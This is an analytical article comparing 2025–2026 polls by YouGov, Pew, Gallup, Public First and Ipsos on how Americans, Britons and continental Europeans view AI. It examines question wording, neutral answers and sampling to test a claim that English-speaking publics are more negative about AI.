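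Answers about catastrophe depend on the wording too. A second Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the October Ipsos poll, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, while 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. People can be "somewhat concerned" about something that could potentially happen without thinking the risk is high.

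None of these figures measures whether people think AI does harm now. In the Reuters poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, but only 39 per cent thought AI's impact was already negative. At least 34 per cent of respondents therefore had the worry without thinking the impact was already negative. People who fear a disaster also do not necessarily want to give the technology up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

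### Is it really half?

The share of Americans who give a negative answer about AI varies with the question. Quinnipiac and Ipsos offered a positive and a negative answer but no neutral one, and 55 and 57 per cent of respondents, respectively, chose the negative. In 2026 polls that offered a neutral answer and asked about AI's impact on society or the country, between 35 and 42 per cent answered negatively. Pew's 52 per cent is the closest to Mandate's 50, but Pew asked about people's feelings rather than AI's impact.

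The Reuters question is the closest in meaning to Mandate's, because both are about AI's effect on society today. Mandate had finished interviewing by early August, and the Reuters figure for that month was 36 per cent, 14 points below Mandate's figure for Americans. Mandate's figure for continental Europeans was almost exactly the same as the Reuters figure, so comparing those two results would show almost no gap between Americans and Europeans. This is a good reason to compare countries only within one survey.

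The lower American figures do not eliminate the gap in Mandate, because a question that produces fewer negative answers in the United States would probably do so in Europe as well. The American polls also help estimate the share of Americans who were neutral or undecided, which Dessewffy leaves out. In the surveys by Pew, Gallup and Annenberg, between 38 and 52 per cent of people were neutral, were undecided or gave no answer. That is well above the level of about 19 per cent at which the gap among people with a view would disappear. Napolitan's figure is much lower, at 20 per cent, but its question was about programs like ChatGPT.

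If 38 per cent of Mandate's American respondents were neutral or undecided, 12 per cent were positive, against roughly 22 per cent in continental Europe. Among those with a positive or negative view, 81 per cent of Americans and 61 per cent of continental Europeans would then be negative. This 20-point gap is wider than the 15 points in Dessewffy's headline. Like the earlier calculation, this one assumes that Mandate's negative and neutral shares come from the same question.

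## YouGov's survey of nine Western countries

A survey by the polling company YouGov is the closest available check on Mandate's result. In August 2025, about a year before Mandate's figures appeared, YouGov asked people in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States about AI. Dessewffy names six of those nine countries in his account of Mandate's survey. YouGov published its results in early December 2025 and said in the headline that people in English-speaking Western countries are more negative about AI than Western Europeans.

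### The samples

YouGov interviewed 12,167 members of its own online panel between 13 and 28 August. According to E-commerce Germany News' *AI in Germany*, YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education, region and voting behaviour, then weighted the answers to match each country's adult population. Each country's interviews took only days. YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025) dates the German interviews to 15 to 18 August and the British ones to 25 and 26 August.

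Anyone can join the panel, so Roser's rule would exclude this survey too. If Mandate also used online panels, both surveys could have the same recruitment errors, and agreement between them would not reveal those errors.

YouGov's American results are detailed enough to show how much weighting reduced their precision. The weights have a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.851. Dividing the 1,128 Americans interviewed by 1 + 0.851² gives an effective sample size of about 654, or 58 per cent of the original. This makes the margin of error on a 50 per cent share 3.8 points, the figure YouGov states, compared with 2.9 points without the adjustment for weighting.

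### Feelings, benefits and drawbacks

YouGov asked how positive or negative people feel about AI in general, with "neither positive nor negative" as the middle answer. In Britain and the United States, 38 to 39 per cent were negative and 25 per cent positive. Spaniards were the most positive, at 37 per cent positive and 21 per cent negative. E-commerce Germany News reports that 34 per cent of Germans were positive and 28 per cent negative. American critics also felt more strongly than supporters, with 19 per cent of Americans "very negative" and 5 per cent "very positive".

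A second question asked whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, Big Tech*, a YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026), gives the results for each country. The last column below is the remainder, so it could be off by a point because of rounding.

| Country | People interviewed | More benefits | More drawbacks | About equal or don't know |
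|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,128 | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| Australia | 1,504 | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Britain | 2,192 | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| Canada | 987 | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| France | 1,002 | 31% | 27% | 42% |
| Germany | 2,316 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Italy | 1,035 | 36% | 22% | 42% |
| Denmark | 947 | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Spain | 1,056 | 49% | 18% | 33% |

Each of the four English-speaking countries is more negative than any of the five continental ones. With each country counted equally, an average of 33 per cent of people in the English-speaking group see more drawbacks than benefits, compared with 21 per cent in the continental group. That 12-point gap is similar to the gaps in Mandate's survey. Continental Europeans are also more likely to see mainly benefits, by 39 per cent to 27, whereas in Mandate's survey they may have been less negative only because more of them took no side.

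National differences in how people answer surveys do not explain the whole pattern. Southern Europeans tend to agree with survey statements, which might make answers about AI more favorable in Spain and Italy, but Danes do not share that habit and their answers were the most favorable after Spaniards'. Translation is harder to rule out, since most people in the four more negative countries presumably answered in English and everyone else answered a translation. But translation could produce the gap only if the versions in all five other languages made AI look better.

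### Seventeen areas of life

YouGov also asked whether AI "has had a positive or negative impact" on 17 areas, or no real impact. These are the net scores for seven of the areas:

| Area | Net scores |
|---|---|
| Healthcare and medicine | +21 to +50 |
| Ease of everyday tasks at work | +15 to +50 |
| Ease of daily life | +17 to +52 |
| Transportation | Germany +43; other countries +8 to +26 |
| Fighting crime | Germany +39; other countries +2 to +14 |
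| Creative culture | Britain −25; Italy +17; Spain +30 |
| Job security | Britain −56; Italy +6; Spain +10 |

People in all nine countries credited AI with practical help, above all in medicine. They also saw harm in several areas, with negative net scores in every country for news and the media, national democracy, international peace and security, dating, and the oldest generations. When YouGov asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 9 to 16 per cent in each country included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war.

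The countries disagreed most about work and culture. On both topics, Britons' views were further from Spaniards' than Americans' were. Among Americans, the net score was −46 for job security and −10 for creative culture, which covers fashion, art, music, film, television and games.

The positive scores for job security in Italy and Spain seem to conflict with another result, that at least 45 per cent of people in both countries expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. People may have been judging the past in one answer and the future in the other. Translation could also explain the conflict, because the Italian phrase *sicurezza sul lavoro* normally means safety at work, and the Spanish *seguridad laboral* often does. If the questionnaires used those phrases, some people were rating AI's effect on accidents rather than redundancies. The split over creative culture, a term without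 this ambiguity, suggests that the difference between Britain and southern Europe is real even if the job-security scores exaggerate it.

YouGov describes greater negativity in English-speaking countries as a trend across all 17 areas, but some countries' results don't fit it. English and colleagues report that 51 per cent of Germans called AI's impact on news and the media negative, the same as in Australia and more than the 49 per cent in the United States. On the running of government, France had a net score of −20, the same as Britain's and lower than Australia's −15.

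### Jobs and careers

In every country, the most common view was that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. This share was highest in Britain and Australia, at 66 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in the United States and 57 per cent in Germany. Across the countries, 6 to 14 per cent expected a net gain in jobs, and 11 to 23 per cent expected losses and gains to be about even.

People were much calmer about their own work. Between 67 and 80 per cent of those with a job were not worried about AI's impact on it, and the English-speaking countries were scattered through the ranking. The familiar division reappeared only when YouGov asked about future careers:

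| Worried about AI's impact on their future career | English-speaking countries | Continental countries |
|---|---|---|
| All those asked | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

The United States was the only country surveyed where more under-30s were worried than not, by ten points. But in every country, most under-30s with a job (61 to 81 per cent) were not worried about their current job.

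These answers suggest that in August 2025, people in English-speaking countries were no more likely to feel personally threatened at work than people in the other countries surveyed, but they were more pessimistic about the future. Direct experience is therefore less likely to explain their general view of AI, although the questions measured worry, not layoffs.

### Use of AI

The nine countries differed little in how many people had tried AI. Between 54 and 71 per cent said they ever used it for leisure or personal reasons, and 11 to 19 per cent did so daily. Among workers and students, 54 to 71 per cent ever used it for work or study, and 13 to 22 per cent did so daily.

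English and colleagues report weekly personal use of AI from further YouGov surveys in September and December 2025, which covered some different countries. It was 43 per cent in the Netherlands, 41 in Spain, 37 in both Canada and the United States, 35 in Italy and Romania, about a quarter in France and 23 in Britain. Spain's lead over the United States is four points, which could be chance, compared with 18 points in Mandate's survey. Mandate asked about chatbots, while YouGov asked about AI in general. Still, Dessewffy's claim that English-speaking publics use AI less fits Britain much better than North America.

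English and colleagues read low use as a deliberate choice, much as Dessewffy does. They note that 65 per cent of Britons and 66 per cent of the French say they know a great deal or a fair amount about AI, and conclude that non-users are actively rejecting it. But someone can know what AI is and have no task for it. The figures are also national totals, so they do not show how much non-users know.

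### Where the line runs

Britain's results are the main reason not to describe the divide as one between America and Europe. Britons had almost the same overall attitude to AI as Americans, but they were more pessimistic than Americans about jobs and rated AI's effect on culture much lower. Canadians and Australians were also negative on balance when asked about AI's benefits and drawbacks. Mandate polled only two English-speaking countries, so it could not show whether the pattern extended beyond them.

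The boundary is not sharp, however. Canada and France differ by only four points in the share who see more drawbacks, and the margin of error on that gap is about four points even before accounting for weighting. English and colleagues group France with Britain and Canada as countries where opinion is split.

The later surveys blur the line further. They included a question on whether AI has a positive or negative impact on society, which is close to what Mandate seems to have asked. The net scores were:

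| Country | Net score for AI's impact on society |
|---|---|
| Britain | −23 |
| United States | −23 |
| France | −13 |
| Australia | −10 |
| Germany | −5 |
| Canada | −2 |
| Poland | +1 |
| Netherlands | +2 |
| Italy | +3 |
| Romania | +17 |
| Spain | +20 |

France was more negative than Australia, and Canada was closer to Italy than to the United States. The four English-speaking countries still averaged about 18 points below the seven continental ones, mostly because of Britain and the United States. General feelings about AI followed a similar order, with Canadians and Germans evenly divided and the French and Australians slightly negative.

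The French and Germans were also more critical of AI than Mandate's combined 35 per cent suggests. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly*, 44 per cent of the French called AI's impact on society negative and 31 per cent called it positive. The article presents the answers as expectations, but the German tables in YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) give the question in the present tense. In those tables, 42 per cent of Germans answered negatively and 37 per cent positively. In the August survey, 44 per cent of Americans called AI's impact on American society negative, the same share as in France a month or so later, and 24 per cent called it positive. The French and German question stood alone and offered "no impact at all" as an answer, while the American one covered one of 17 listed areas and offered "no real impact", so small differences between these shares mean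 little.

English and colleagues suggest that English-speaking countries may be an early warning for the European Union, because social and commercial changes have often reached them first. A survey taken at one time cannot test this. Supporting it would take several years of answers to the same question, showing continental opinion moving towards the earlier British and American levels. The idea would also need to explain why Canada, which shares a language and a border with the United States, was about as divided over AI as Germany.

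### Are only continental Europeans undecided?

YouGov's results do not fit well with Dessewffy's idea that only the continental publics are undecided. In each of the nine countries, between 33 and 40 per cent of people said they felt neither positive nor negative about AI. Americans were at the bottom of that range, but Germans were only three points higher, at 36 per cent.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 41 to 45 per cent that Social Europe gives for five continental countries in Mandate's survey. Mandate's figures include people who answered "don't know", and they concern AI's merits, not feelings about it. YouGov's question on benefits and drawbacks is a better match, and 42 per cent of Italians, 42 per cent of the French and 41 per cent of Germans took neither side on it, compared with 45, 44 and 41 per cent in Mandate's survey. In the four English-speaking countries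 the share was 39 to 42 per cent. If people answered Mandate's question similarly, about four in ten Americans and Britons probably took no side in that survey either.

That inference has two weaknesses. More people may have formed an opinion in the year between the surveys; Quinnipiac found that fewer Americans gave no opinion in 2026 than in 2025. The neutral share also depends heavily on the wording. In another YouGov poll of Americans, on 8 to 11 August 2025, only 16 per cent said that AI's effects on society will be neither positive nor negative. Less than a week later, 33 per cent chose "neither positive nor negative" to describe their feelings about AI. A small difference between Mandate's and YouGov's neutral shares is therefore not evidence that opinions differed.

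Comparisons within YouGov's survey avoid both problems, and they also distinguish "don't know" from "about equal". Among Germans, 30 per cent thought that AI's benefits and drawbacks were about equal and roughly 11 per cent did not know. Among Americans, the figures were 20 and 19 per cent. About 40 per cent of each public therefore took neither side, but the Americans in that group were more likely to say they did not know.

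## Pew's surveys and the worried countries of southern Europe

Pew's international surveys are the main evidence against a simple split between worried Americans and calmer Europeans. In 2025, Poushter and colleagues reported that 50 per cent of Americans, 50 per cent of Italians and 47 per cent of Greeks were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median across the 25 countries surveyed was 34 per cent.

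Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* mentions that Italy matched the United States, but the headline puts Americans first. Greeks may have been just as concerned as Americans. The gap between the two countries is three points. Pew asked 5,023 Americans, and if it interviewed about 1,000 Greeks, the margin of error on that gap is at least 3.4 points.

### Ten European countries in 2025

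Pew telephoned Europeans between January and April 2025 and questioned its American panel in June. These are the results for the United States and every European country in the survey:

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–34 | More concerned, ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 54% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 34% | 58% |
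| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 18% | 59% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 31% | 46% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 24% | 45% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% | 24% | 44% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 25% | 42% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 48% | 16% | 26% | 41% |
| Hungary | 33% | 47% | 18% | 23% | 40% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 24% | 36% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 20% | 35% |

Italians and Germans are 21 points apart, a wider gap than Mandate found between Americans and continental Europeans. Mandate and YouGov both found Britons nearly as negative as Americans, but in Pew's survey they were 11 points less concerned than Americans and level with Spaniards. Australians (49 per cent) and Canadians (45 per cent) were much closer to Americans, so Britain is the only one of the four English-speaking countries whose Pew result clearly departs from the pattern in YouGov's data.

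Italy, Greece and Spain had the lowest shares of neutral answers in Europe. Van Herk and colleagues found that people in Mediterranean countries favour extreme answers, which could inflate the southern figures for concern. The same habit should also inflate excitement, so its effect can be checked by leaving out the neutral answers. Among people who took a side, 81 per cent of Italians and 82 per cent of Greeks were more concerned than excited, compared with 83 per cent of Americans and 63 per cent of Germans. Spain drops from joint third among the ten European countries to seventh, at 67 per cent. Answering habits may therefore account for some of the concern in Spain, but not for the high figures in Italy and Greece.

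### How the gap compares with Mandate's

If each of the nine continental countries counts equally, the average share who were more concerned than excited is

(50 + 47 + 39 + 37 + 35 + 34 + 33 + 31 + 29) / 9 = 37.2 per cent

which is 12.8 points below the American figure. Mandate's gap was 15 points. The choice of countries and the method of combining them make little difference here. The average is also 37.2 per cent for the six continental countries that Dessewffy names, and about 37 per cent if the nine are weighted by population. The median is 35 per cent, which would make the gap exactly 15 points. Without Italy and Greece, the average is 34 per cent and the gap is 16 points. The two worried countries therefore narrow the gap by about three points, but most of it remains.

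The close match with Mandate is partly luck, because Pew asked about feelings and Mandate about effects on society. Dessewffy's figures do not show whether continental Europeans are more positive than Americans or only more undecided. In Pew's survey they were both. On average, 44 per cent of them gave the neutral answer and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, each about six points higher than in the United States. Among people who took a side, 83 per cent of Americans and 70 per cent of continental Europeans were more concerned than excited. That gap is as wide as the one in the full sample, so neutral answers do not account for it.

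Pew's British figure is harder to reconcile with Mandate's. Britons were less than two points above the continental average in Pew's survey but 11 points above it in Mandate's.

### Older Italians and Greeks

Older people account for most of the unusual concern in Italy and Greece. Greeks aged 50 and over were the most concerned in Europe and Greeks under 35 the least, a gap of 41 points. In the United States, the gap between the same age groups was seven points.

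The gap between Americans and continental Europeans depends heavily on age. Across the nine continental countries, the gap averaged 23 points among adults under 35 and ten points among those aged 50 and over. Young Italians were the most concerned young people in Europe, but they were still 13 points below young Americans.

Italy and Greece also have older populations than the United States, which raises their national levels of concern about AI. Roughly 29 per cent of American adults are under 35 and 46 per cent are 50 or over. If Italy and Greece had the same age structure, about 47 per cent of Italians and 44 per cent of Greeks would be more concerned than excited, around three points lower than Pew found in each country.

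### The 37-country survey of 2026

Pew published a larger survey on 17 September 2026, about a week after Dessewffy's English article. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern had grown in some of the 37 countries and was especially widespread in high-income ones. Pew surveyed 50,838 people between February and June, according to *Intelligenza artificiale, il 55% degli italiani teme una perdita di posti* (Pace, 2026), an article on an Italian news site. The American answers come from Pew's June survey.

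TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the medians across all the countries. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary on a Russian news site, gives the results for Australia and Canada. The last two columns below show the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years and the share who expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor.

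| Country | More concerned, 2025 | More concerned, 2026 | Fewer jobs | Wider gap between rich and poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 49% | 53% | 76% | 52% |
| United States | 50% | 52% | 71% | 46% |
| Canada | 45% | 50% | 61% | 41% |
| Italy | 50% | 49% | 55% | 36% |
| Median of all countries polled | 34% | 37% | 46% | 28% |

Pew polled 25 countries in 2025 and 37 in 2026, so the three-point rise in the median does not show a trend. Italy's one-point fall and the American rise could both be chance. Canada's five-point rise is near the limit of what chance could produce with samples of about a thousand. АПН names Australia, the United States, Brazil and Canada as the most concerned countries, which means that no European country was above 50 per cent.

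Concern rose in parts of Europe. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026) reports an increase in Hungary, where a third of people had been more concerned than excited in 2025. According to АПН, the growth in concern over recent years came from young people and was especially noticeable in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. In both Poland and Sweden, only 24 per cent of under-35s had been more concerned than excited in 2025. Americans under 30 had become more worried earlier. A later rise among young Europeans is what English and colleagues would expect if English-speaking countries are an early warning for the European Union, though two surveys a year apart are a weak test.

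### Jobs and inequality

"Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries. Across the countries, a median of 9 per cent expected more jobs, 13 per cent expected little difference and 25 per cent were not sure. Only South Koreans and Australians were more pessimistic than Americans.

Greeks came close to Americans on this question too, with 68 per cent expecting fewer jobs. The figure was 61 per cent in Britain and 60 per cent in France, and Horváth reports that half of Hungarians expected losses. Some of the gap between these countries and the United States may come from uncertainty rather than optimism, since only 14 per cent of Americans were not sure, well below the median. As TechSpot points out, Pew had asked about jobs before only in the United States, so these surveys cannot show whether Europeans have become more pessimistic.

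Forty-two per cent of Greeks expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 46 per cent of Americans. АПН reports that in every country more people expected a wider gap than a narrower one, and that in most countries no more than 10 per cent expected AI to narrow it.

Young people are often more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs, even where they are less worried about AI in general. Pace reports that adults under 35 were more likely than those over 50 to expect job losses in several countries, including France and Sweden. Yet in the 2025 survey, older people were more concerned about AI in daily life, by 17 points in France and 12 in Sweden.

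### Rich countries and poorer ones

The contrast between high- and middle-income countries is clearest on jobs. Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected AI to add jobs (27 per cent) than to remove them (26 per cent). In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure". TechSpot adds that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because people with less money and education were more often unsure. Some of the difference between high- and middle-income countries therefore reflects how many people have an opinion.

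In 2025, general concern about AI was only modestly higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. The share of people more concerned than excited averaged 36 per cent across the 16 high-income countries and 32 per cent across the nine middle-income ones, using simple averages. But it was 16 per cent in South Korea, a high-income country, and 48 per cent in Brazil, a middle-income one.

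National income is a poor explanation for the gap between Americans and Europeans. Americans are richer than Europeans and more concerned, but within Europe, people in Greece and Italy are more concerned than people in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, which are richer. Greeks are also more pessimistic about jobs than the French, which is hard to explain by TechSpot's suggestion that people in rich countries fear for white-collar jobs in particular.

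In 2025, the French and Germans were more likely than Americans to have heard or read a lot about AI. The shares were 52 per cent in France, 51 per cent in Germany and 47 per cent in the United States, followed by 45 per cent in Italy, 41 per cent in Britain and 34 per cent in Greece. Across the ten European countries, concern tended to be slightly lower where more people had heard a lot, with a correlation of about −0.4. Ten countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the figures don't support the idea that Europeans will become as worried as Americans once they hear more. By 2026, more than half of people in Germany, France, Sweden, the Netherlands, Britain and Italy had heard a lot about AI, while the American figure had barely changed, at 48 per cent. In Hungary, however, awareness and concern rose together, with the share who had heard a lot increasing from 38 to 49 per cent.

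### Why Italians look worried to Pew and relaxed to YouGov

In Pew's survey, concern about AI outweighed excitement among Italians by about four to one, but in YouGov's a few months later, in August 2025, more Italians saw mainly benefits in AI than mainly drawbacks. Britons were much less concerned than Italians in Pew's survey but more likely than Italians to see mainly drawbacks in YouGov's.

Pew is unlikely to have interviewed Italians during a temporary scare, because their concern was almost the same a year later. The neutral option does not explain much of the difference between the surveys either. Thirty-seven per cent of Italians chose it in Pew's survey, and 42 per cent chose it or did not know in YouGov's. About the same proportion took a side in both surveys, but the larger side was different in each.

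A better explanation is that feeling concerned about AI differs from judging that it will do harm. Pew's 2026 survey can be used to test this because it includes questions about both. Italians were about as concerned as Americans, but 16 points less likely to expect job losses and ten points less likely to expect a wider gap between rich and poor. They were also six points less likely than Britons to expect job losses, although Britons had been 11 points less concerned than Italians the year before. Pew asked all these questions, so the difference between its samples and YouGov's cannot explain this pattern. Italians seem uneasy about AI without expecting especially bad results from it.

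Another Italian poll, by the research company Youtrend, had similar results. Aise's *il 73% degli italiani teme la perdita di controllo umano sull’ia* reports that 73 per cent of Italians were very or fairly worried about AI escaping human control, while only 8 per cent of those who do or would like to do mainly computer-based work feared losing their job. Zazoom's *Ai sondaggio Youtrend* (2026) adds that 40 per cent of Italians thought AI's effects would depend on the rules. Its headline says that only 8 per cent of Italians expect negative effects, which may be a loose description of the job-loss figure.

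Greece looks different. Greeks were close to Americans on concern, jobs and inequality, so their pessimism would probably show up in a survey that asked for judgements. YouGov did not poll them, and neither did Mandate, as far as Dessewffy's article shows. Among the Europeans surveyed, Greeks and Italians also had the least trust in their own country's ability to regulate AI, which could be a cause or a result of their concern.

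YouGov also asked about feelings, and the countries came out in much the same order as for AI's impact on society, which is some evidence that feelings alone don't explain the Italian results. The explanation therefore has to be about concern in particular, which people can have about something they generally like. Translation might add to the effect. Pace translates Pew's answer as *più preoccupato che entusiasta*, and *entusiasta* is arguably stronger than "excited", so fewer people might choose it. But Spanish has almost the same pair of words, and Spaniards were 11 points less concerned than Italians. If Pew used similar translations in both countries, the wording cannot explain that difference.

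The other main explanation is that the pollsters recruited people differently. Pew telephoned Italians, while YouGov questioned members of an online panel. In many countries, people who are online almost constantly are less worried about AI. In Greece, 20 per cent of them were more concerned than excited, compared with 52 per cent of people who were online less often. The national figure was 47 per cent, which implies that about 16 per cent of Greek respondents were online almost constantly. If half of the sample had been, the national figure would have been 36 per cent. Weighting such a sample by age would correct only part of the error.

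That could affect Mandate's results too, if it used online panels. Concern varies little with age in the United States but a great deal in southern Europe. If it varies with internet use in the same way, a panel with too many heavy internet users would understate concern more in Italy than in America, exaggerating the gap between them.

However, recruitment does not explain the British results. A surplus of heavy internet users should make Britons look calmer on YouGov's panel than on Pew's telephone survey, but they looked more negative. The difference between the questions fits both countries' results better, if Italians are uneasy about a technology they expect to be useful and Britons are less uneasy but doubt its benefits. To measure how much each explanation contributes, a pollster would have to ask a random sample of Italians and Britons both questions, interviewing half of them by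 telephone and half online, and then repeat the questions on an ordinary online panel.

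## Wider surveys by Public First, Gallup and Ipsos, and whether users worry less

In 2026 Public First, Gallup and Ipsos each published a survey covering many countries outside the West. Public First asked what AI will do to society, Gallup asked which emotions people feel about it, and Ipsos asked separately whether it makes them nervous and whether it excites them. Such differences can affect how countries rank, as when Italians and Britons swapped places after the question changed from concern to benefits. Gallup also compared daily users of AI with people who have never used it, which helps test Dessewffy's idea that low use is a sign of scepticism.

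### Public First: better or worse for society

Public First, a research firm based in Britain, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports that the firm asked each year from 2024 to 2026 whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents, society and the next generation. Of the three surveys, this one has the question closest to Mandate's because both firms asked about society as a whole, although Mandate asked about harm that has already happened rather than future effects.

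The survey covered five of Mandate's nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. GZERO Media (2026) ranked the survey's 15 countries by net score and found Americans and Canadians the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Poles were not among the five most negative.

The ranking matches Mandate on Americans but not on Britons, who were less negative than the French. YouGov's late-2025 surveys also found the French clearly negative about AI's impact on society, though less so than Britons. In those surveys, Canadians were only slightly negative. Either they expect AI to do more harm than it has done so far, or their opinion of AI worsened in the following months.

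Dahlkamp gives the American answers on society for all three years. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Year | Better | Worse | Neither answer | Worse, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39% | 34% | 27% | 47% |
| 2025 | 40% | 36% | 24% | 47% |
| 2026 | 31% | 40% | 29% | 56% |

The net score fell from +4 in 2025 to −9 in 2026. A net score has a wider margin of error than a single percentage, because one person who changes sides moves it twice. For a positive share *p* and a negative share *q* among *n* people, it is

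margin of error = 1.96 × √( ( *p* + *q* − ( *p* − *q* )² ) / *n* )

If Public First interviewed about 1,200 Americans, an equal share of its total, the margin of error on the 2026 net score is 4.7 points. If the previous year's sample was the same size, the margin of error on the change is about seven points, so the 13-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the fall came from the nine-point drop in optimism. The pessimistic share rose by only four points, which chance could almost explain.

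The 40 per cent who said "worse" match the negative share in Pew's February survey, but the 31 per cent who said "better" are about twice Pew's positive share. Pew offered a neutral answer, which probably drew more people from the positive side than from the negative, as in other American polls.

Public First's result gives another estimate, 29 per cent, of the share of Americans in Mandate's survey who took no side. If that is right, 21 per cent were positive, and 70 per cent of those with a view would have been negative. That is nine points above the continental figure of 61 per cent, a smaller gap than the other American polls suggest.

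Americans were more hopeful about their own lives. Dahlkamp reports a net score of +5, down from +15 in 2024, and −4 for the next generation, down from +10. He says optimism about society fell most among Americans aged 18 to 24, from a net score of +4 in 2025 to −13 in 2026, and that young Britons answered similarly. But a national sample of 1,200 would include only about 140 people that young, so the margin of error on their 17-point fall would be about 20 points. Pew and Gallup also found young Americans becoming more negative, so the decline is credible, but it would take a larger sample to show that they changed more than older people.

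The survey also weakens Dessewffy's description of AI as an issue of low salience. When Public First asked what worried people most about the next five years, slightly more than a third included AI development, according to GZERO Media, more than included immigration or energy security. That figure covers all 15 countries, and people answering a long questionnaire about AI may be more likely to name it, but it still suggests that more than a few voters care about the issue.

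### Gallup: curiosity and worry

Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. Gallup runs the project with Microsoft, which sells AI products, and plans to extend it to about 140 countries. Gallup's report, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), concludes that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries but that worry is high in Western ones.

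Across the countries, a median of 81 per cent of adults knew of AI tools and 43 per cent had used one at least once, according to the Russian news site report *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) gives 43 per cent as the share who use AI daily. That daily figure cannot be right, because daily use averaged 29 per cent in seven rich Western countries and 17 per cent in the other 30.

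Gallup's figures on emotions cover only people who had heard of AI. In Singapore 96 per cent had heard of it, but in Malawi the figures leave out 88 per cent of adults. Across the countries, a median of 72 per cent of this group felt at least one positive emotion about AI and 41 per cent felt at least one negative one. Positive emotions were more common than negative ones in 34 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

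That result is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because the most common positive emotion was curiosity, and people can be curious about something they dislike or fear. Gallup's questions about AI's effects are a better guide. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports 25 countries where most people aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but only 18 where most expected it to be good for their country. According to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), 36 per cent of Americans thought AI would mostly help their country, compared with 77 per cent of Singaporeans.

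Worry was the most common negative emotion. Antipov lists the seven countries where it was highest, and the last column adds Pew's 2025 results for comparison:

| Country | Worried about AI (Gallup, 2026) | More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 74% | 50% |
| Netherlands | 67% | 34% |
| Canada | 64% | 45% |
| Britain | 63% | 39% |
| New Zealand | 61% | not polled |
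| Ireland | 60% | not polled |
| Malta | 57% | not polled |

English is the main language in five of the seven and an official language in Malta. The Netherlands is the exception, and it probably ranks so high because Gallup's question differed from Pew's. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and 48 per cent of the Dutch felt both equally. Gallup let people report worry whatever else they felt, so many of that 48 per cent could have said yes. In Pew's survey, 82 per cent of the Dutch were at least as concerned as excited, close to the 85 per cent of Britons and 88 per cent of Americans. But in YouGov's late 2025 surveys, slightly more Dutch people called AI's impact on society positive than negative.

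Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote the report, told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but he had not yet seen results for Germany or France. Pew found Germans the least concerned of ten European publics in 2025, so their answers will be a good test of his claim. For now, Gallup's published ranking offers little information about the continental countries in Mandate's survey, because none of the six that Dessewffy names is among the seven most worried.

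Diego-Rosell suggests that general stress may affect how Americans, Egyptians and Palestinians answer questions about AI, and says Gallup's data cannot separate that stress from feelings about AI itself. Gault adds that insiders have been telling Americans that AI could end all life. The interviews ended in July, so the alarming news of September 2026 could not have affected them, though earlier warnings may have.

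### Ipsos: nervous and excited at once

The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey, covered 32 countries in 2026. On average, 50 per cent of people said products and services using AI make them nervous, and 51 per cent said these make them excited. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes the two feelings as nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same person.

People can be both excited and nervous about AI without contradicting themselves. Ipsos asks about each feeling separately, so respondents don't have to decide which is stronger. A nurse might look forward to software that shortens her paperwork but dread the same software deciding how many nurses the hospital needs. Some people are excited about the next two years but nervous about the next twenty, and others find big changes both thrilling and frightening.

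The national percentages do not show how many people are both nervous and excited. If 50 per cent are nervous and 51 per cent are excited, the overlap could be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. Only individual answers can narrow that range. Even those may overstate the overlap, because Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree with each statement, and someone who tends to agree with statements will agree with both.

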